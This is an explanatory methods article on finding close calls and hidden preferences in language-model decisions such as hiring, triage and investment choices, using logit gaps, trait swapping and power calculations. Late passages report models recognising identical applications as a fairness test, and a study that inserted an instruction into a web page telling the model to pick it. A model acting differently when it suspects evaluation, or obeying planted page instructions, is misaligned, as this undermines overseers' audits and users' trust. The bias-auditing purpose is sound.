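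*Who Gets the Kidney?* compared how people and language models choose between two patients. Its first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Across all pairs, 17.3% of the human choices went against the majority. Eight models answered the same questions 60 times each at temperature 1. The share of answers that went against a model's own majority ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

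The models look more decisive than people in this comparison, but it sets disagreement between different people against changes in one model's answers. If 17 out of 100 people always favour one patient and the remaining 83 always favour the other, a model that perfectly copied any one of them would never flip.

A second version of the experiment avoided this problem because each person could report their own indecision by choosing to flip a coin. Most models rarely chose the coin, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less often than people did. The models still rarely chose the undecided option when it was reworded, for example as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

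Training four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people made them undecided more often, but usually not in the cases where the people were undecided. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Even a good model might not improve on those figures. If people flipped the coin in a quarter of cases regardless of the patients, a model that flipped at the same rate would miss 75% of their flips. In the earlier experiment, people's coin flips were spread fairly evenly across the pairs, so there may have been little pattern for the models to learn.

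### Why people and models disagree

A decision that is close for people can be clear for a model with different values. In another experiment from *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people generally favoured a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of health or drinking, so a choice between a young and an old patient would never be close for them. Given pairs of patients that had divided people in an earlier study, most models often showed a consistent preference for the patient most people had rejected. Measuring the margins more precisely would not remove this kind of disagreement.

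Models can also miss information that people use. In the emotion study, the models' labels matched people's fairly well for gratitude, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.76 across comments, but poorly for realization, at 0.06 to 0.18. Words such as "thanks" signal gratitude, whereas realization often depends on context. Similarly, Riedler and colleagues found that when most annotators said a photo contradicted the statement, the models agreed only 4–42% of the time. A photo that is clear to most people may therefore leave a model uncertain, or confident in the wrong answer.

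Training that pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 weakens some measures more than others. If training multiplied every logit gap by five, the ranking of decisions by gap would stay the same, and so would its rank correlation with human splits. Repeated runs would become much less informative. The minority share of a decision with a gap of 1 would fall from 27% to 0.7%, so ten runs would usually show no flips. Stated confidence can also cluster at a few values. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values for all 2,100 decisions in Burleigh's study.

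Unclear instructions can make people disagree about what a question means, even when the options are far apart. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their 14 tasks, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the new rules, several recent models' agreement with people reached 0.54 to 0.64, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, perhaps because the longer rules were harder for them to follow. It is therefore worth testing instructions on a few people before treating disagreement as a sign that a decision is close.

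Pooling people with different views can hide agreement between a model and one group. Suppose 90% of one group says yes to a question and 90% of an equally large group says no. A model that reproduced one group's judgments would have a large margin, but the pooled 50–50 vote would make that margin look like a mistake. Comparing the model's margins with each group's vote separately would reveal the match.

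## Sorting decisions by margin and testing for a hidden preference

A hidden preference is a tendency to favor a trait that should not affect the decision. It mostly shows in close calls, so a tester has to find those first. But the preference also affects the model's scores and how often its decisions flip, and can make a close call look clear.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), seven open models chose between pairs of investments, with each pair shown in both orders. Position decided the choice if a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs when the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% when the two investments should have been equally attractive, given the study's estimate of each model's tastes. The average content margins in these three groups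 were 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine models compare pairs of résumés that differed by zero to three relevant qualifications. The models could decline to choose. When one applicant was better qualified, the models overrated the weaker applicant about equally often regardless of that applicant's race and gender. When the applicants were equally qualified and awards or memberships revealed their race and gender, the models picked White men in 14% of cases and applicants from the other groups in 24% on average. A test with only unequal pairs would have missed this difference.

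### When the preference is part of the margin

Suppose Kim is better than another applicant, Novak, by 0.1 on the logit scale. Kim also has a trait that should not count, and the model's preference for it adds 3, making the logit gap 3.1. The model then picks Novak in about 4% of samples at temperature 1. The decision looks clear by either measure, although the applicants are almost equal on merit.

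Swapping the trait separates the two parts. The tester gives the trait to Novak instead of Kim and changes nothing else. Kim's gap is now 0.1 − 3 = −2.9. The average of 3.1 and −2.9 is the merit margin, 0.1, and half their difference is the preference, 3.

The order of the applicants needs swapping too, which makes four prompts. If the first position is worth 1, Kim's gaps are:

| Who has the trait | Kim first | Kim second |
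|---|---|---|
| Kim | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Novak | −1.9 | −3.9 |

The average of all four gaps is again 0.1. The row averages are 3.1 and −2.9, which gives the preference of 3. The column averages are 1.1 and −0.9, which gives the position effect of 1.

This arithmetic assumes that the effects add up. Two more prompts can test this, one in which both applicants have the trait and one in which neither does. Kim's gap, averaged over both orders, should be close to 0.1 each time. If it isn't, the trait probably counts for more with one applicant than with the other, and the prompt without the trait is the better measure of merit. Effects can also vary with the difficulty of the choice. For Gemma 2 9B in the investment study, the average position effect was about 0.8, but it differed by 0.9 between the easiest, middle and hardest thirds of the pairs. Running all four prompts for every pair is therefore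 safer than subtracting one average correction from the whole set.

Sorting by the raw gap can hide a preference completely. Suppose the merit lead of the applicant with the trait ranges evenly from −5 to 5, and the preference again adds 3. If a tester keeps only the pairs with a raw gap between −1 and 1, that applicant is worse by 2 to 4 in all of them. The applicant wins half of these pairs, because the tester has selected the ones in which merit cancels the preference. If the tester instead keeps the pairs with a merit lead between −1 and 1, the applicant with the trait wins 95%.

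Without access to logits, a tester can count choices under both versions, but the counts contain less information. Ten runs of each version would probably give something like 10–0 for Kim with the trait and 0–10 without it. These counts would show that the choice follows the trait, but not whether the merit margin is 0.1 or 1. A strong position effect can also hide a preference. If the model always picks whoever comes first, every trait wins exactly half the time across both orders, as if the model had no preference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) left a DeepSeek model out of one comparison because its choices were locked to a position. The logits could still reveal both the merit margin and the preference in such a model.

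Human ratings also avoid the problem if the tester first removes the trait, since raters may share the preference. People who compare Kim and Novak without seeing the trait would mark them as evenly matched.

### The procedure

1. Choose a margin that fits the question. To find out whether a trait sways choices between equally good applicants, sort by the merit margin or by human ratings made without the trait. To find out which decisions might change after a software update, sort by the raw gap, because the preference is part of what holds those decisions in place. If the model reasons before it answers, estimate both margins from whole traces.

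A pass/fail outcome can also miss even large effects when scores are far from the pass mark. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and its average score from MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. But the model shortlisted both versions every time.

2. Write down the cut-offs, the main test and the rules for excluding items before looking at any outcomes. A tester who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Ten different cut-offs on the same data overlap, so the risk is smaller, but it is still well above 5%. A pilot set, which the tester then discards, is a good place to try out cut-offs.

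3. Measure the margin and the outcome on separate runs. If a tester selects items that split 5–5 in ten runs and then counts the winners in the same ten runs, the result is 50% by construction. With logits, a similar precaution is to use one wording for the margin and another for the outcome. The language should stay the same, however. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six choices per model.

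4. Sort the pairs into strata, and keep every version of a pair in the same stratum. Otherwise the groups may contain different applicants. This happened in one part of a study by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, who tested how five models rated job applications under Black and White names. With reworded instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points. But the two groups of names had appeared on different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same ones.

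5. Plant a preference of known size and check that the test finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran added an artificial disparity of 0.50 to a set of rankings, their method recovered 0.48. It recovered 0.08 of a planted 0.10, but with an interval that included zero, so it could not reliably detect effects that small.

6. Report the trait's win rate in each stratum, with the number of pairs and a confidence interval, and then plot it as a curve.

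The table shows what the strata should look like if the model follows the value-plus-noise rule at temperature 1 and each pair appears with the trait on either side.

| Merit margin | Wins for the trait, preference of 0.4 | Wins for the trait, preference of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 95% |
| 1 | 58% | 93% |
| 2 | 54% | 86% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 63% |
| 6 | 50.1% | 52% |

A weak preference has almost no effect by a margin of 4, while a strong one affects even decisions that most people would call clear. If the model chooses the option with the trait equally often at every margin, the margin is probably not measuring merit.

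A curve uses the data better than a few strata do, because it doesn't treat margins of 0.1 and 0.9 as the same. Psychologists plot how often people give a certain response against the strength of the stimulus, and call the result a psychometric curve. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) notes that these curves are typically S-shaped and that economists use a similar one, in which the horizontal axis is how attractive an option is. For the applicants, the tester can fit

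P(Kim) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(km + bt + ps))),

where m is Kim's merit margin, t is 1 if Kim has the trait and −1 if Novak has it, and s is 1 if Kim comes first and −1 otherwise. The fit estimates k, b and p. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model of the same kind for ranking chatbots, with separate terms for ability, position and a judge's affinity for particular models.

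The preference shifts the curve sideways by b/k, the lead in merit that Novak needs to cancel Kim's trait. For example, if m counts extra qualifications, k is 1.5 and b is 3, then the trait is worth as much as two qualifications.

### Reading the measures together

A tester with all three measures should cross-tabulate them. In this table, the human ratings come from people who did not see the trait, the gap is the raw logit gap, and flips include changes after repeating, rewording or reordering.

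| People | Raw gap | Flips | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Small | Many | A close call | Use it to test for preferences |
| Close | Large | Few | A hidden preference, or a difference the raters missed | Swap the trait |
| Close | Large | Many | A strong position effect, or a gap read after a single reasoning trace | Swap the order and sample whole traces |
| Close | Small | Few | A low temperature or reused replies | Check the settings |
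| Clear | Small | Many | The model misses something, or a preference cancels merit | Swap the trait and test the model's grasp of the facts |
| Clear | Small | Few | The model sees little difference, but the settings suppress flips | Check the settings, then swap the trait |
| Clear | Large | Many | Position or wording outweighs merit | Swap the order and check the rewordings |
| Clear | Large | Few | A clear decision | Check that people and the model choose the same applicant |

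Pairs of applicants that raters consider close but the model separates by a wide margin are the most useful for discovering preferences. Suppose there are 60 such pairs, and swapping a famous university between the applicants reverses the model's choice in 45 of them. The university explains those 45 choices. In the other 15, the same applicant wins both times, so the model is responding either to a real difference that the raters overlooked or to a trait that the tester has not thought of.

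Some traits that sway a model's choices are hard to guess. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that GPT-4o and most of the other models tested favoured résumés they had written over human-written ones of similar quality. In simulated hiring rounds, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. To find such a trait, the tester can list what the 15 winners have in common. With so few pairs, the winners will share some feature by chance, so the tester then has to swap that feature in new pairs to see whether it affects the model's choice.

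The same preference can also cause the opposite disagreement, in which people find a pair clear and the model doesn't. If Kim has the trait but is worse than Novak by 2.9, the preference of 3 brings the raw gap to 0.1, and the model looks undecided. Swapping the trait, so that Novak has it instead, changes the gap to −5.9. This shows that the model seemed undecided only because its preference for the trait offset Kim's lower merit.

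### Items balanced by construction

A tester can write close calls instead of searching for them. The simplest are two copies of the same résumé that differ only in the trait. The tester can also use gambles of equal average value, such as a 90% chance of $40 and a 30% chance of $120, which are both worth $36 on average, and attach the trait to each in turn, for example by naming a different bank as the provider. In addition to close calls, Castleman and colleagues wrote pairs that differ by one, two or three qualifications. This sorts the pairs into groups by margin, and the model's preferences can't affect the grouping. GPT-5 picked the better applicant in 83–90% of pairs that differed by one qualification and in 98–99% of those that differed by three.

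A model may prefer one of two options even when they were designed to be equally attractive. Every model in the investment study was averse to risk, and a risk-averse model would prefer the 90% gamble whoever offered it. The investments that should have been equally attractive had an average content margin of 1.8, which corresponds to choosing one of them 86% of the time. Testers therefore need to swap the trait in constructed items too, and they should measure the margins of these items instead of assuming they are zero.

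The trait can also be relevant to the decision. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with different ethnic groups and genders to 100 résumés from Singapore. They point out that robotics club membership may indicate technical interest, which an employer could reasonably value. To check whether relevance explained their results, they varied only the stated languages, for jobs with no language requirement. The version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models.

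In the main experiment, each of these résumés competed with a copy that had no such section. Across 18 models, the average win rate was about 10 percentage points from 50%, while the best and worst groups differed by only 6.5 points. Much of the difference from 50% may therefore come from having an extra section, not from what it says. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found direct evidence of this in nine open models. When the models had to choose, they preferred a résumé with the section to one without it 65% of the time if the section had no ethnic cues, and 59–63% of the time if it did. Comparing two résumés that both have the section avoids this problem.

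Tests with identical applications have a different weakness: a model can notice that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, sets of four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. The models were allowed to declare ties, and did so every time. They also declared a tie for every set in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When asked to say in their own words what the request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as a test of fairness or bias, even when race did not vary. The ties could be a sign of fairness, a response to being tested or the correct answer for identical text, and the experiment doesn't show which.

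The researchers solved this by varying the quality of the applications within each set and balancing the names across many sets. The models never tied these applications, and only 2% of their unprompted descriptions mentioned a fairness test. But the pairs are no longer close by design, so the tester has to estimate each application's merit from the other sets in which it appears.

Allowing ties also changes the result. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between a résumé with Anglo cues and one with cues for another group, the other groups' selection rate was 0.39 times the Anglo rate. When ties were allowed, the difference disappeared, and seven of the nine models chose a tie for at least 94% of pairs. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, partly because the models overwhelmingly picked the first résumé. But an employer with one vacancy can't accept a tie, and whatever breaks the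 tie decides who gets the interview. The test should handle ties the same way as the system it is meant to represent, and should present every pair in both orders.

Finally, constructed items may not have the ranking their makers intended. The 15 experts whom Roy and colleagues consulted agreed with the intended ranking of the résumés 81% of the time on average. Models often write the résumés, so a judge could also favour its own style. To check for this, Castleman and colleagues used both Gemini and Claude as writers, and found that neither necessarily did better on résumés it had written. Real close calls also tend to involve different strengths, such as more experience against better qualifications, and a preference might work differently in those cases. A sensible test set includes both kinds, with separate results for each.

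### How many close calls a test needs

Suppose the trait wins 60% of close calls and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each pair contributes one choice, the number of close calls is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.1 is the difference between 60% and 50%. If one item in ten is a close call, the tester has to measure the margins of about 1,940 randomly chosen items to find 194 close calls.

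Testing without sorting takes far more items. If the preference has no visible effect on the other 90%, the option with the trait is chosen 51% of the time overall, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 19,600 items. If the sorting is poor and only half of the supposed close calls are close, the win rate falls to 55% and the number of items needed rises from 194 to about 780.

Using each pair twice, with the trait on either side, roughly halves the number of pairs. The tester scores a pair +1 if the trait wins both times, −1 if it loses both times and 0 otherwise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for such paired data as

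N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / δ)²,

where δ is the average score and σ_D its standard deviation. With a 60% win rate at exact ties, δ is 0.2 and σ_D² is 0.48, so N is about 95 pairs, or 190 choices. Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut, which is to take the answer from a calculator for unpaired data and multiply it by one minus the correlation. Depending on the calculator, this can give about half the correct number. In one example, three of five formulas and tools led to 515 items when the correct figure was 1,028.

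Using logits further reduces the number of pairs needed, because half the difference between the two gaps estimates the preference for each pair. A 60% win rate at a tie corresponds to a preference of about 0.4 logits. If the estimates vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 logit, about 49 pairs are enough: (2.8 × 1/0.4)² = 49.

Other features of the design raise the number of close calls needed. If the 194 close calls come from about 20 job adverts, with ten pairs each and a correlation of 0.05 between pairs from the same advert, the tester needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many, or 281. Testing ten traits and dividing the 5% significance level by ten raises the original 194 to 330.

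Showing that a preference is absent takes still more data. If the trait wins exactly half of 194 close calls, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 57%, so a win rate of 55% remains possible. The tester should decide in advance how large a preference would matter and collect enough data to exclude it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for hiring, with a limit of 0.067 places in a ranking of four. They extended the experiment when the first interval was too wide, and concluded that any penalty for Black names was at most 0.052 places. In lending and medical triage, their data were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places.

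### Fixed cut-offs, quantiles and regression to the mean

A tester can define close calls by a fixed cut-off, such as a merit margin below 1, or by a quantile, such as the closest fifth of the items. Quantiles guarantee enough items in each group, but the closest fifth of an easy set may contain no close calls. If margins are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in one set and from 5 to 15 in another, the closest fifth covers 0 to 2 in the first set and 5 to 7 in the second, where a fixed cut-off of 2 would correctly select nothing.

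To compare models, the tester should set fixed cut-offs in units of each model's noise scale σ, not in raw logits. Cut-offs at 1σ, 2σ and 4σ are a reasonable starting point for the main analysis. Quantiles are more useful for human ratings, because a 5 from one panel may not mean the same as a 5 from another. Many items will have the same rating, though, so the tester needs a rule for items that fall on a quantile boundary.

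With either method, items selected for a small measured margin will on average have a larger margin when measured again. This is regression to the mean, and it happens because some of the selected items really are close, while others were selected because noise pushed their measured margin towards zero.

Regression to the mean can look like a preference. Suppose the nominally better applicant in each pair always has the trait. That applicant's true margin averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. When the measured margin is 0, the best estimate of the true margin is a weighted average of the measurement and the overall mean. The variances are 4 and 1, so the weights are 4/5 and 1/5, and the estimate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. At temperature 1, applicants with the trait would win about 59% of these measured ties even if the model had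 no preference for the trait.

Trait swapping prevents this false alarm because each applicant has the trait half the time, so any remaining difference in merit cancels out. Noise can still put clear decisions in the close group, which weakens the measured effect. Averaging several readings before sorting reduces this mixing. The tester can also measure the selected items again and report the new margins, but using the second measurement to drop items would reintroduce the same problem.

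Striking individual cases need the same caution. Roy and colleagues found no significant difference in average scores between surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. But in one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a weakened IT résumé 55 points under one surname and 78 under another, although both versions had scored 85 before the researchers removed two qualifications. Each résumé had 80 versions with different names, and some of the large differences favoured the disadvantaged group. The largest of so many differences will usually shrink when the test is repeated, and new runs with the same names would show whether this one does.

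### Filters that drop close calls

Researchers often have good reasons to remove near-ties. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a model are responsible when persuasive text changes its answer. In one task, a model chose the best of four web pages for a search query. The researchers then added an instruction to one page telling the model to pick that page, and recorded whether the choice changed in 998 comparisons.

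They noticed that the outcome of a near-tie could depend on the type of graphics processor, so they analysed only cases where the chosen page led the next one by at least 0.10 in probability, both before and after the persuasion. The table shows how many changed decisions this filter removed.

| Model | Changed decisions | Left after the filter | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 432 | 231 | 47% |
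| Llama 3 8B | 587 | 528 | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 308 | 300 | 3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 311 | 305 | 2% |

The filter makes sense for locating the responsible parts of the model, and Sun and colleagues applied it only after calculating how often persuasion worked. The filtered counts would be a badly misleading measure of how easily each model's decisions change, because OLMo changed more decisions than Gemma or Qwen before the filter and fewer after it.

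The same threshold removes more decisions in some cases than in others because the same lead in probability can correspond to different logit gaps. If two pages share all the probability, a lead of 0.10 means 0.55 against 0.45, a logit gap of 0.2. If they share only half of it, the same lead means 0.30 against 0.20, a gap of 0.4. Models with extreme probabilities also have few decisions below any fixed threshold. Requiring the lead both before and after persuasion removes decisions that began as near-ties and became clear afterwards, and these decisions are among the easiest to sway.

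Other common cleaning steps have a similar effect, such as dropping items on which annotators disagree or on which the model's answer varies between runs. Excluding ties does not always have this effect. One analysis in *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values shape their answers, includes only cases in which the model's preference scores for two activities differ. Without a difference, there is no preferred activity to look for. This filter removes ties in preference but can keep ties in merit.

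The tester can keep near-ties that change between machines in the data by running them several times and averaging the results. If a filter is unavoidable, the tester should report how many items the filter removed for each model and separately report the trait's win rate among those items.
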